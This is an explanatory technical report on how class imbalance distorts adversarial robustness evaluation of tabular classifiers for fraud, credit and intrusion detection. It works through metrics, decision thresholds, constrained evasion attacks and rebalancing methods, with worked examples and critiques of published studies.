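# How class imbalance affects adversarial robustness evaluation for tabular classifiers

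## Rare positives, decision thresholds and adversarial examples in tables

Tabular classification assigns each row of a table to a class based on the values in its columns. A row may describe a card payment, a loan application or a minute of network traffic, and its columns hold amounts, dates, categories and counts. Fraud detection, credit scoring and intrusion detection usually use two classes. The positive class is the one the classifier has to detect, such as fraud, default or intrusion, and all other rows are negative. Positives tend to be rare. *FDB* (Grover, Li and colleagues, 2022), a collection of public fraud datasets, reports ratios of fraudulent to legitimate cases as low as 1 in 10,000. The share of a table's rows that are positive is its prevalence, written π.

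The people behind the positive rows also have a motive to disguise them. Someone paying with a stolen card can choose a smaller amount or a different shop, and Grover and colleagues list this kind of adaptation among the features that distinguish fraud detection from other work on tables. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to stay correct when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Researchers evaluate it by making such alterations themselves and counting the errors. When only one row in 200 is positive, the result depends heavily on which rows they count.

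### Scores and the decision threshold

Most classifiers give each row a score, often an estimate of the probability that the row is positive. A separate rule then flags the row as positive if its score exceeds a threshold, τ. *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, from the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, separates the statistical problem of estimating probabilities from the practical problem of acting on them. By default, scikit-learn flags a row when the estimated probability exceeds 0.5.

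The default threshold is rarely right when one kind of mistake costs far more than the other. Suppose a missed fraud costs a bank $196 and a false alarm costs $4 in staff time. For a payment with fraud probability *p*, letting it through costs 196*p* on average, and flagging it costs 4(1 − *p*). Flagging is cheaper when *p* exceeds 4/(4 + 196), which is 0.02. In general, the best threshold is the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs, provided that the scores are accurate probabilities, which many classifiers' scores are not. In a scikit-learn example, the tuned threshold for an insurance company's classifier is also near 0.02. Tuning the threshold changes the classifier's decisions but not its scores.

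Lowering the decision threshold τ can add flagged rows but never removes any. Some of the added rows are positives that the classifier would otherwise have missed, and the rest are false alarms. Each threshold therefore sets a trade-off between missed positives and false alarms, and any count of the frauds a classifier catches holds only for the threshold used.

### Four outcomes and four rates

Suppose a bank's classifier screens 100,000 transactions, of which 500 are fraudulent, so the fraud rate π is 0.5%. At the chosen threshold, it flags 400 of the fraudulent transactions and 500 legitimate ones. A confusion matrix shows the four possible outcomes.

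| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 400 (true positives) | 100 (false negatives) | 500 |
| Legitimate | 500 (false positives) | 99,000 (true negatives) | 99,500 |
| Total | 900 | 99,100 | 100,000 |

Four rates follow from it:

- Recall is the share of positive rows that the classifier flags: 400 of 500, or 80%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of negative rows that it flags: 500 of 99,500, or about 0.5%.
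- Precision is the share of flagged rows that are positive: 400 of 900, or about 44%.
- Accuracy is the share of all rows that it classifies correctly: 400 plus 99,000 out of 100,000, or 99.4%.

Recall is calculated only from the frauds, and the false-positive rate only from the legitimate payments. Precision and accuracy use both classes, so they depend on the proportion of frauds in the table. A program that flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99.5%, slightly higher than the bank's working detector, because it would be right about every legitimate payment and wrong only about the 500 frauds.

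### Evasion attacks on a table

An evasion attack changes an input to a trained classifier so that the classifier misjudges it. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters during training. A fraudster mounting an evasion attack alters a positive row to try to push its score below τ. The altered row is called an adversarial example.

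The usual definition comes from research on images. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 papers, state it for a classifier *f* and an input *x* whose true class is *y*. An adversarial example *x′* has to satisfy two conditions:

‖*x′* − *x*‖ₚ ≤ ε and *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*

The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. The subscript *p* determines how that change is measured. With *p* = 2, it is the straight-line distance between the old row and the new one, across all columns. With *p* = ∞, it is the largest change in any single column.

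Analysts normally divide each numeric column by its standard deviation before measuring distance, so that dollars and days count equally. If payment amounts have a standard deviation of $200, a budget of 0.1 with *p* = ∞ lets the attacker shift the amount by up to $20 and, at the same time, every other numeric column by a tenth of its own standard deviation. This works badly for categories. The common "one-hot" encoding gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. Switching from Visa to Mastercard therefore changes two columns by 1 each, ten times the budget, even if a thief holds both cards and can switch easily. The budget measures numerical distance, which is only loosely related to how difficult or expensive a change is for the attacker.

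A small enough change to an image's pixels leaves it looking the same. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that this guarantee does not carry over to tables. Changing a loan applicant from "employed" to "unemployed" alters only one field, but it may also change the correct decision. Many other small changes produce a row that could not exist. A tabular attack therefore needs constraints beyond its perturbation budget.

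Some limits depend on which fields the attacker controls. A borrower can restate an income or ask for a smaller loan, but cannot edit a credit bureau's records. Similarly, in *FENCE*, Chernikova and Oprea (2019) built a table of botnet traffic with 756 columns and let the attacker change only the 432 that hold statistics on the traffic an infected machine sends. They also assumed that the attacker can only add traffic, because the security monitor has already logged the earlier connections and the attacker cannot reach those logs.

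Other limits concern the values in a single feature. An age must be a whole number in a plausible range, and a one-hot block must contain exactly one 1. Rules between columns are harder to satisfy because changing one column forces changes in others. For example, an average must lie between the minimum and the maximum, and a web address cannot be shorter than its hostname. *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) lists 360 such rules for the botnet table, 326 of them linear.

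Loans supply a good example of a non-linear rule, which Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *FraudBench*, a robustness benchmark for financial tables, include among their checks. The monthly instalment on a loan follows from the amount *L*, the monthly interest rate *r* and the number of months *t*:

instalment = *L* · *r*(1 + *r*)ᵗ / ((1 + *r*)ᵗ − 1)

A $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has a monthly instalment of $332.14. If the attacker cuts the amount to $9,000, the instalment must fall to $298.93. A row that pairs $9,000 with the old instalment might fool the classifier, but the lender could not have issued such a loan, and a simple consistency check would reject the row. A feasible example is an altered row that obeys all the rules and changes only fields under the attacker's control.

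Chernikova and Oprea's procedure searches for an adversarial example, assuming the attacker has full knowledge of the model. At each step, the algorithm finds the changeable column with the steepest effect on the attacker's objective and shifts it in the direction that helps the attacker. It then updates every column tied to that one by a rule. If the row is now further from the original than the budget allows, the algorithm halves the shift and tries again. It stops when the classifier's decision flips or it reaches its step limit. Attackers without this knowledge have to rely on the model's outputs for trial inputs or develop the attack on a substitute model of their own.

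### The bank's detector under attack

Suppose fraudsters disguise half of the 400 frauds that the bank's classifier was catching. The classifier still misses the 100 frauds it missed before, and the legitimate payments don't change.

| | Before the attack | After the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 400 | 200 |
| Frauds missed | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms | 500 | 500 |
| Recall | 80% | 40% |
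| False-positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Precision | 44% | 29% |
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 99.2% |

The attack succeeds on 200 of the 400 frauds that the classifier had detected, so the attack success rate is 50%. Robust recall is the share of all positive rows that the classifier still flags after the attack, here 200 of 500, or 40%. Robust accuracy is the share of evaluated rows that the classifier still classifies correctly. It is 99.2% over all 100,000 transactions, but 40% over the frauds alone, where it equals robust recall. A paper could correctly report either figure as robust accuracy.

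Accuracy barely moves because it is a weighted average in which the frauds carry almost no weight:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false-positive rate)

With π at 0.005, the first term contributes 0.4 percentage points to the bank's 99.4% accuracy, and the legitimate payments contribute the other 99. An attack on frauds can change only the first term, so a 40-point fall in recall lowers accuracy by 0.005 × 40 = 0.2 points. If the fraudsters had disguised all 400 detected frauds, recall would have dropped to zero and accuracy to 99.0%.

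Because this range is so narrow, unrelated changes can easily hide the effect of an attack. If the bank cut its false alarms from 500 to 300 in the same period, accuracy would return to exactly 99.4%, even with 200 more frauds going through than before. Without that cut, the attack raises total errors from 600 to 800, so accuracy does fall, but it counts every error equally. If a missed fraud costs $196 and a false alarm costs $4, the bank's losses nearly triple, from $21,600 to $60,800.

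### Prevalence in the common datasets

How much accuracy understates an attack's effect depends on π, which varies by a factor of about 300 across the public tables that robustness studies use most. The sizes and rates below for the three payment-fraud datasets come from Zeng and colleagues. Those for the other four come from *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tables. The last column applies the formula above to each rate.

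| Dataset | Positive class | Rows | Prevalence | Accuracy lost if recall falls by 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card fraud (CCFD) | Fraudulent card payment | 284,807 | 0.17% | 0.07 points |
| Sparkov | Simulated card fraud | 1,296,675 | 0.6% | 0.24 points |
| CTU-13 | Botnet traffic | 198,128 | 0.7% | 0.28 points |
| IEEE-CIS | Fraudulent online payment | 590,540 | 3.5% | 1.4 points |
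| WiDS | Death of an intensive-care patient | 91,713 | 8.6% | 3.4 points |
| Lending Club (LCLD) | Loan not repaid | 1,220,092 | 20% | 8 points |
| Phishing URLs | Phishing address | 11,430 | 50% | 20 points |

CCFD has the rarest positives. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi (2015), in *creditcard*, describe it as two days of payments by European cardholders in September 2013, with 492 frauds. For confidentiality, they replaced every field except time and amount with principal components, which are weighted mixtures of the original columns. Nobody outside the project can tell which components a thief could influence or what rules connect them, so feasibility is least meaningful in the dataset with the lowest prevalence. IEEE-CIS comes from real online purchases, but most of its fields are also anonymous. Sparkov's fields are readable because a program generated them.

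Several of the positive rates need checking. Grover and colleagues give 5.70% for Sparkov, but *Class Weighting versus Amount Conditioning in Credit-Card Fraud Detection* (2026) reports 7,506 frauds in the same 1,296,675 rows, or 0.58%, so the higher figure looks like a misplaced decimal point. The two published versions of Lending Club differ in size, at 1.22 million and 1.34 million rows, but both have a positive rate of 20%.

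In CTU-13, the share of malicious rows depends on what the compilers count as a row and on which part of the table they measure. According to Stratosphere IPS's *The CTU-13 Dataset*, its creators recorded traffic at a Czech university in 2011, ran a known piece of malware in each of thirteen captures and labelled the results by hand. Chernikova and Oprea used three of the captures, in which botnets account for 4.1% of individual connections. After they summarised the connections by port in one-minute windows, 3,869 of 198,128 rows were malicious, or 2.0%. Simonetto and colleagues report a table of exactly the same size but give the rate as 0.7%. Their figure may describe only the test portion, since the 407 malicious rows that Chernikova and Oprea used for testing would make up 0.74% of its roughly 55,000 rows.

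The 50% share of phishing pages is deliberate. Hannousse and Yahiouche (2020), in *Towards Benchmark Datasets for Machine Learning Based Website Phishing Detection*, recommend balanced datasets because earlier experiments had found that classifiers do worse on unbalanced ones, and they collected their web addresses accordingly. This balance is convenient for training but does not match the rate at which people encounter phishing pages. If the bank's detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, were tested on a table with equal numbers of frauds and legitimate payments, the same attack would reduce its accuracy from 89.7% to 69.7%.

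## How rarity changes detection with and without an attacker

The attack on the bank's detector barely changed its accuracy because frauds make up so little of the table. Rarity can also affect the detector itself in three ways, even without an attacker. It raises the decision threshold if the analyst wants the fewest total errors, it can leave too few positive rows to learn from, and it lowers precision because even a small false-positive rate produces many false alarms when negatives vastly outnumber positives. Each of these effects changes how much damage an attack appears to do.

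### What prevalence leaves alone

Write *s*(*x*) for the score of row *x*, and *x′* for the same row after the attack. Then:

recall = P(*s*(*x*) > τ, given that *x* is positive)

robust recall = P(*s*(*x′*) > τ, given that *x* is positive)

Both probabilities are calculated from positive rows only, and the false-positive rate from negative rows only. Changing the prevalence π therefore changes neither recall nor the false-positive rate, with or without an attack, as long as the classifier, the threshold, the attack and the mix of rows within each class stay the same.

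The bank could check this by deleting 90% of its legitimate payments at random. Frauds would then make up 4.8% of the table instead of 0.5%. The detector would still catch 400 of the 500 frauds before the attack and 200 after it, and would still flag about 0.5% of the remaining legitimate payments. So when recall differs between a table with many positives and one with few, something other than prevalence has changed, usually the threshold or the training data.

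### The threshold that minimises errors

Suppose that positive rows have scores with a normal distribution around +1.5, negative rows have scores around −1.5, and both have a standard deviation of 1. These scores are not probabilities, but a higher score still means a likelier positive. The threshold *b* with the fewest total errors is the score at which positives and negatives are equally common, after allowing for how many of each the table holds:

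π · exp(−(*b* − 1.5)²/2) = (1 − π) · exp(−(*b* + 1.5)²/2)

Taking logarithms cancels the squared terms and leaves 3*b* = ln((1 − π)/π), so

*b* = ln((1 − π)/π)/3

A row with this score has a 50% probability of being positive, so scikit-learn's default threshold of 0.5 puts the boundary in the same place if the classifier's probabilities are accurate.

Recall is Φ(1.5 − *b*), where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *z*. If an attacker lowers the score of every positive row by 0.5, recall becomes Φ(1 − *b*).

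| Prevalence | Boundary *b* | Recall | Recall under attack | Points lost | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 93% | 84% | 9 | 10% |
| 10% | 0.73 | 78% | 61% | 17 | 22% |
| 1% | 1.53 | 49% | 30% | 19 | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 21% | 10% | 11 | 54% |

Every row of the table uses the same attack and the same two score distributions; only the boundary changes. At 1% prevalence, the classifier misses half the positives even without an attack.

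The last two columns rank the cases differently. The attack removes the most points of recall at a prevalence of about 2%, and fewer at 0.1%, where the classifier has little recall left to lose. The attack success rate, which is the share of detections lost, keeps rising as positives become rarer, because a high boundary cuts through the upper tail of the positive scores. Most detected positives therefore score only just above the boundary, and a small push takes them under. A paper that reported only the points lost could make the 0.1% classifier look more robust than the 1% classifier, although the attacker hides more than half of the positives the 0.1% classifier had detected.

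If the analyst instead sets the threshold to keep the false-positive rate at 1%, the boundary is at 0.83 at every prevalence. Recall falls from 75% to 57% in all four cases.

The boundary rises only because total error gives a missed fraud and a false alarm equal weight. With the bank's costs of $196 per missed fraud and $4 per false alarm, the boundary that minimizes cost is lower by ln(49)/3, or 1.30. At 2% prevalence, this exactly cancels the effect of rarity, and recall returns to its balanced-case values of 93% before the attack and 84% after it. At the bank's actual prevalence of 0.5%, the same costs would give 85% before the attack and 70% after it.

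Accuracy hides the loss of detection. As prevalence drops from 50% to 1%, the error-minimising classifier's accuracy rises from 93.3% to 99.4%, while its recall nearly halves. Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021) point out in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* that the best ordinary classifier for two such classes always gets more accurate as they become less balanced. They prove that a classifier optimised against a large enough attack can break this pattern, making more errors on clean data at a mild imbalance than at perfect balance.

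Optimising for robustness can also push the boundary further up. *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2020) derives the classifier that makes the fewest errors when the attacker may shift any row, positive or negative, by up to ε. It is the ordinary error-minimising classifier for two classes whose averages have each moved ε towards the other. In the example above, the averages become +1 and −1, and the boundary becomes ln((1 − π)/π)/2. At 1% prevalence that is 2.30, the same boundary that the ordinary classifier uses at 0.1%. At 1% prevalence, the robust classifier's recall is 21% without an attack and 10% with one, compared with 49% and 30% for the ordinary classifier.

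The classifier with the best robust accuracy catches a third as many disguised positives. Because there are 99 times as many negative rows as positive ones, it mainly protects against attacks that make negative rows look positive, which a fraudster has no reason to attempt.

*Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extends the analysis to other measures of perturbation size and to correlated columns. Its formula for each class's error gives the same clean recall as the table above. In one example with about 12% positives, the ordinary classifier misses fewer than 0.1% of positives on clean data, while the robust one misses half. The paper also finds that imbalance has a quite different effect when the data have heavier tails than a normal distribution. Amounts of money often do, so the percentages here illustrate the mechanism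 but are not forecasts for a real table.

### Too few positives to learn from

The example assumes that the classifier separates the classes equally well at every prevalence, but a classifier trained on few positives usually separates them less well. Suppose the gap between the classes' average scores shrinks from 3 to 2. At a false-positive rate of 1%, recall then falls from 75% to 37% without an attack, and from 57% to 20% under the same attack. Moving the threshold can raise recall, but only by allowing more false positives.

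This route depends more on the number of positives than on their share of the data. Ten times as much data from the bank would contain ten times as many frauds at the same prevalence. Reweighting the classes or duplicating rare rows during training can shift the boundary, but neither adds new examples of fraud.

### Precision falls even when recall does not

Precision depends on prevalence directly. With recall *R* and false-positive rate *F*,

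precision = π*R* / (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

For the detector with the false-positive rate fixed at 1%, the attack lowers recall from 75% to 57%. Its precision falls from 99% to 98% with equal classes, from 43% to 36% at 1% prevalence, and from 7% to 5% at 0.1% prevalence. The attack explains little of the variation in these precision figures. Most of the gap between 99% and 7% comes from the number of negatives.

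In intrusion detection benchmarks, malicious traffic can outnumber benign traffic, the reverse of a working network. *CICIoT2023*, which contains traffic from 105 household and office devices, has 46.8 million rows, of which only 2.3% are benign according to the class counts in *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026). A program that flagged everything as malicious would have a precision of 97.7% on that dataset, but 0.1% on a network where one connection in a thousand is malicious.

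An evaluation can also change prevalence by accident. Alatawi (2026), in *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS*, tested fifteen intrusion detectors on 1.27 million network flows, of which 18.2% were malicious. For the attacked test, Alatawi kept these flows and added 205,224 malicious flows altered to fool a neural network, which raised the malicious share to 29.6%. On average, the share of normal flows among those the detectors let through fell from 97% to 86%. A rough calculation from the average rates suggests that about 3 of those 11 percentage points would have been lost even if the detectors had caught altered flows as often as unaltered malicious ones, because there were more malicious flows to miss.

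The enlarged test set also makes the fall in recall, which Alatawi gives as 87% to 67%, look smaller, because the 67% averages over altered and unaltered attacks. If the detectors still caught 87% of the unaltered attacks, they caught only about 45% of the altered ones.

### Rare intrusions in ACI-IoT-2023

In *Categorical Robustness Assessment for Machine Learning based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Raj, Bastian and colleagues (2026) conclude that rare kinds of intrusion, already hard to detect on clean data, became "completely undetectable" under attack in many scenarios. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a table of 1.23 million network flows, and trained three classifiers to label each flow as benign or as one of eleven kinds of intrusion. The first is a neural network that they call a CNN, although all its layers are fully connected. The others are an LSTM, a network designed for sequences,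 and a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.

Their clean results use F1, which combines precision and recall. For a given class, F1 equals 2*TP*/(2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*), where *TP* is the number of rows correctly given that label, *FP* is the number wrongly given it, and *FN* is the number of rows of that class given another label. The table shows six of the twelve classes.

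| Class | Test rows | Share | CNN F1 | LSTM F1 | Forest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Port scan | 88,270 | 35.8% | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Benign | 66,299 | 26.9% | 0.985 | 0.989 | 1.000 |
| Dictionary attack | 7,418 | 3.0% | 0.993 | 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Vulnerability scan | 4,616 | 1.9% | 0.985 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| UDP flood | 142 | 0.06% | 0.343 | 0.518 | 0.967 |
| ARP spoofing | 1 | under 0.001% | 0.041 | 0.095 | 0.000 |

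These counts come from the test set. They conflict with the paper's opening table, which lists only 6,380 dictionary attacks in the whole dataset, fewer than the test set alone contains.

Rarity makes no visible difference down to a share of about 2%. The two classes that do badly have 142 test rows and one test row. Raj and colleagues attribute the failure on ARP spoofing, the class with one test row, to a lack of training examples, of which there were four or five. But the two neural networks must have detected that row, because their F1 scores are above zero and F1 is zero whenever *TP* is zero. An F1 of 0.041 therefore means one correct detection and 47 false alarms, and 0.095 means one correct detection and 19 false alarms. The low scores came entirely from low precision, since recall was 100% in both cases, although a single row is weak evidence about recall.

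The UDP flood scores are harder to interpret. The CNN's F1 of 0.343 on 142 rows could mean that it found all of them and raised 544 false alarms, or that it found 29 and raised none. The forest learned the class from roughly 570 training rows, so scarcity alone cannot explain the neural networks' trouble with it.

Raj and colleagues then attacked every test row, including benign ones, with two standard methods. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes each column by ε in a single step, in whichever direction increases the classifier's error. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes 40 smaller steps and keeps each column within ε of its original value. A forest has no gradient, so they tested it on the rows altered to fool the CNN. At ε = 0.1, a tenth of a standard deviation per column, FGSM cut the CNN's accuracy from 99% to 50% and PGD cut it to 29%. The LSTM's accuracy fell to 51% and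 30%. The forest's accuracy had already fallen to 27% at ε = 0.01.

For individual classes under attack, the paper has charts and a description in words instead of a table of scores:

- Under FGSM at ε = 0.1, both neural networks did worst on benign traffic, where F1 fell from nearly 1 to about 0.2.
- Reconnaissance, which covers the various scans, lost up to 78% of its F1.
- Brute force, which here means dictionary attacks, lost as little as 0.04% under similar conditions.
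- The CNN still recognised some DNS floods, ICMP floods and scans under FGSM at ε = 0.1.
- Under PGD at the same budget, the LSTM held up better on benign traffic and the CNN on operating-system and vulnerability scans.
- The forest's F1 dropped below 0.4 in every category except brute force at the smallest budget.

Among the well-populated classes, the type of traffic explains the differences better than rarity does. Brute force is the rarest of these classes, at 3% of the test rows, yet it suffered least. Benign traffic suffered most, although it makes up 27% of the rows, and reconnaissance makes up 43%. It is less clear why brute force holds up. Raj and colleagues point to a score of theirs that is above 8 for brute force and below 1.5 for several kinds of scan. But they calculate it as the average distance between rows of the same class, so it measures how spread out a class is, not how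 far it lies from the others.

A collapse in F1 is not enough to establish that UDP floods and ARP spoofing are "undetectable" under attack. That claim needs their recall under attack, which the paper does not give. Because the attack also alters benign rows and common intrusions, false positives from those rows can ruin a rare class's F1 even if its recall is unchanged. At ε = 0.1, FGSM makes the CNN mislabel about 124,000 rows. If just 1% of those rows are labelled "UDP flood", that class's F1 cannot exceed 0.19, even if the CNN still recognises all 142 real floods. The same number of false positives would barely change a common class's F1. The two rare classes may still be undetectable, but the published scores don't show whether the CNN missed the floods or detected them along with many false alarms, and the ARP spoofing result is based on only one row.

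The forest's accuracy stays near 27% at almost every budget, and its overall F1 is about 0.11. A classifier that called every row benign would get nearly the same scores, 26.9% and 0.11. But Raj and colleagues say the forest failed completely on benign traffic, so it is unclear which label it defaults to. They also concede that the attacks would result in broken network packets. An intruder might therefore be unable to produce the altered rows, whose columns include the flow's identifier and timestamp.

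### Loan defaults at 20% prevalence

Defaults are much more common in consumer lending. In *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (a newer type of network) on 396,030 Lending Club loans to predict which borrowers would default. They label repaid loans 1 and defaults 0, but this report treats default as the positive class.

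The attacks changed only fields that an applicant could plausibly misstate. FGSM, PGD and DeepFool altered income, debt-to-income ratio, and the balance and utilisation of revolving credit to make defaulters look like good borrowers. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth test, salt-and-pepper noise, has no target class. It sets some values to their minimum or maximum and can also swap the loan's purpose or the postcode. Each cell below gives recall and then precision for defaults, for classifiers trained on clean data.

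| Test data | Logistic regression | Neural network | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 75.6% / 54.1% | 76.5% / 53.4% | 75.8% / 54.2% |
| FGSM | 65.2% / 50.4% | 67.8% / 50.4% | 65.9% / 50.7% |
| PGD | 65.2% / 50.4% | 67.8% / 50.4% | 65.9% / 50.7% |
| DeepFool | 56.1% / 46.5% | 64.4% / 49.0% | 60.2% / 48.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 73.7% / 48.6% | 74.3% / 48.0% | 73.9% / 48.8% |

The figures in the DeepFool row are the least certain, because a second set of results in the same paper gives a recall of 75.1% for the neural network and 50.5% for the transformer.

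The three targeted attacks did not change the false-positive rate, which stayed at 15.7% for the logistic regression and the transformer and 16.4% for the neural network. Only the attacks' changes to defaulters' rows had any effect. For the logistic regression, FGSM removed about 1,280 correct detections from each test fold of 62,599 loans, while the number of false alarms stayed at roughly 7,900. Recall fell by 10.4 points but precision by only 3.7, because false alarms already made up nearly half of the flagged loans. Noise barely changed recall but raised the false-positive rate to between 19% and 20%, and precision fell by more than it had under FGSM.

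The paper shows the class balance only in a chart, but its other figures imply that about 19.7% of the loans in each fold were defaults. The neural network flagged 17,688 loans per fold with a precision of 53.4%, so about 9,445 of them were real defaults. Its recall was 76.5%, so each fold held about 12,350 defaults in total. A default rate of 19.7%, a recall of 76.5% and a false-positive rate of 16.4% give a precision of 53.4%, which matches the reported figure. With the same recall and false-positive rate but a default rate of 1%, precision would be 4.5%.

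The classifiers separate the two classes unusually well. Their ROC AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen default looks riskier than a randomly chosen repaid loan, is about 0.90. When Niewzwaag and colleagues repeated the experiment on loans from Prosper, another lending platform, it was 0.70 to 0.71. The neural network's recall there was 65% and its precision 38%, even though its figures imply that defaults were more common than on Lending Club, at about 26%. The high precision on Lending Club therefore comes from the separation between the classes, and a very informative column may be responsible. Postcode is worth checking, because Niewzwaag and colleagues kept it as an input and a lender would not normally expect it to be so informative.

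Of the three routes, only precision has much effect in this study. Each classifier had roughly 49,000 defaults to learn from, and training gave defaults more weight, which offsets rarity's effect on the threshold. The results therefore show how an attack affects a moderately uncommon class that the classifier has learned well, and they cannot be generalized to fraud at a prevalence of 0.2%.

The attack may let applicants change their data more than they realistically could. The authors scaled every numeric column to between 0 and 1, so a budget of 0.1 is a tenth of the column's range. Incomes in the raw data go up to $8.7 million, so unless the cleaning step removed the largest incomes, an applicant could overstate their income by about $870,000.

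## What reweighting, oversampling and adversarial training do to a rare class

Analysts with few positive rows usually give those rows more weight, copy them or generate new ones. Adversarial training, the main defence against evasion attacks, trains the classifier on altered rows. Any of these methods can raise recall under attack by ranking disguised frauds higher relative to legitimate payments. But they can also raise it by flagging more rows of every kind, which lowering the decision threshold also does, without retraining.

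### Class weights and copied rows

Training looks for the classifier with the lowest average loss, a penalty for wrong or unconfident scores. Class weighting multiplies the loss of every positive row by a factor ρ. If a classifier trained without weights would give a row the fraud probability *p*, the weighted one gives it

*p′* = ρ*p* / (ρ*p* + 1 − *p*)

Weighting keeps the rows in the same order, since *p′* rises whenever *p* does. The weighted score exceeds 0.5 exactly when *p* exceeds 1/(1 + ρ). The bank has 199 legitimate payments for every fraud, so a "balanced" weighting uses ρ = 199 and moves the effective threshold on *p* from 0.5 to 0.005. The bank could flag the same payments by training without weights and setting τ to 0.005. The scores would then remain usable as probabilities, whereas weighting turns a 2% chance of fraud into a score of 80%.

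Random oversampling copies positive rows until the class reaches a chosen size. A fraud case that appears 199 times adds as much loss as one with a weight of 199, so oversampling has the same effect as reweighting.

Both results assume that the classifier is flexible enough, and the table large enough, for the scores to match the true probabilities. In practice, a decision tree may choose different splits when the weights change, which can improve or worsen the ranking.

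Class weights can become extreme. Raj and colleagues used random oversampling and also weighted each class in inverse proportion to its size. With the original class sizes, this weighting makes one ARP spoofing flow count as much as over 50,000 benign flows, which may be why their CNN raised so many false alarms for ARP spoofing.

### SMOTE

SMOTE, the synthetic minority over-sampling technique, creates new positives. It picks a positive row *xᵢ*, picks one of its five nearest positive neighbours *xⱼ*, and places a new row at a random point on the line between them:

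*x*_new = *xᵢ* + λ(*xⱼ* − *xᵢ*), with λ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1

SMOTE can change the ranking because it adds synthetic positives where the data had none. This helps if rows between two frauds tend to be frauds too, but if legitimate payments lie between them, the classifier learns to classify those payments as fraud.

Interpolation can also create rows that violate the relationships between columns. For example, a $10,000 loan at 1% a month over 36 months has an instalment of $332.14, and one at 2% a month over 60 months has an instalment of $287.68. The midpoint is a loan at 1.5% over 48 months with an instalment of $309.91, but the correct instalment for that loan is $293.75. A classifier trained on such rows could learn to recognise incorrect instalments instead of signs of default.

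### What rebalancing achieves on clean data

*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, 2026) compared SMOTE with no resampling on 636 dataset-classifier pairs, made from 106 datasets and six types of classifier.

| Measure | Share of pairs in which SMOTE did better |
|---|---|
| G-mean | 83.5% |
| F1 | 61.8% |
| ROC AUC | 49.7% |
| PR-AUC | 34.3% |

G-mean is the square root of the product of recall and the share of negatives left unflagged. Like F1, it depends on the threshold, while ROC AUC and PR-AUC (the area under the precision-recall curve) depend only on how the model ranks examples. SMOTE therefore did well on metrics that moving the threshold can improve, and no better than chance, or worse, on metrics that depend only on the ranking. With random forests and gradient boosting, tuning the threshold without resampling beat SMOTE even on G-mean, by about 0.04.

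Weaker classifiers gain more from resampling. Intharah and colleagues cite a 2019 benchmark by György Kovács in which SMOTE improved a decision tree's ranking, raising its average ROC AUC from 0.812 to 0.881. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) concludes that SMOTE's gains in tree ensembles usually justify a small loss of accuracy in the probabilities, but that random undersampling, which discards negatives, does serious damage. On clinical tables, *Tipping the Balance* (2026) finds that resampling barely changes ROC AUC and often makes the probabilities much worse, which matters for any threshold set from misclassification costs.

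*Systematically Optimized CNN-Transformer with Focal Loss for Imbalanced Intrusion Detection on NSL-KDD* (2026) tests SMOTE and ADASYN on NSL-KDD, an older intrusion dataset. SMOTE raised recall on remote-to-local intrusions, in which an outsider tries to gain access to a machine, from 80% to 95%, but lowered precision from 89% to 69%. For every 100 such intrusions, that is 15 more detections and about 32 more false alarms. ADASYN, a variant that generates more rows near negatives, gave 84 detections and 78 false alarms in total. It caught fewer intrusions than SMOTE and raised more false alarms, and a change of threshold alone could not produce both effects.

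*CLIMB* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison on tabular data, testing 29 methods on 73 real datasets. Every method builds on decision trees, and the ensembles combine 100 of them. The table gives average precision, a common way to compute PR-AUC, for the 28 datasets where the largest class is less than five times as large as the smallest, and for the six where it is more than 50 times as large. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classes' recalls. All figures are percentages.

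| Method | Average precision, ratio under 5 | Average precision, ratio over 50 | Balanced accuracy, ratio over 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No balancing | 51.0 | 42.6 | 74.6 |
| Class weights | 51.2 | 41.7 | 73.1 |
| Random oversampling | 51.1 | 41.7 | 73.1 |
| SMOTE | 51.6 | 37.1 | 77.2 |
| Random undersampling | 49.4 | 18.9 | 81.8 |
| Balanced random forest | 57.7 | 32.9 | 88.0 |
| OverBagging | 58.4 | 56.4 | 72.4 |
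| Self-paced ensemble | 59.3 | 57.5 | 85.9 |

Class weights and random oversampling have the same scores at high imbalance, as the theory predicts. Random undersampling raises balanced accuracy by seven points but cuts average precision by more than half, so whether it appears to help or hurt depends on which metric is used.

The self-paced ensemble, which trains each new tree on negatives chosen by how hard they were for the earlier trees to classify, does well in all three columns. It is unclear how much of this comes from rebalancing, because the comparison doesn't include an ordinary ensemble of 100 trees trained without it. A fully grown tree gives almost every row a score of 0 or 1, so averaging 100 of them produces a much finer ranking even without rebalancing. Liu and colleagues also tested the methods with wrong labels, missing values and extra imbalance, but not with an attacker.

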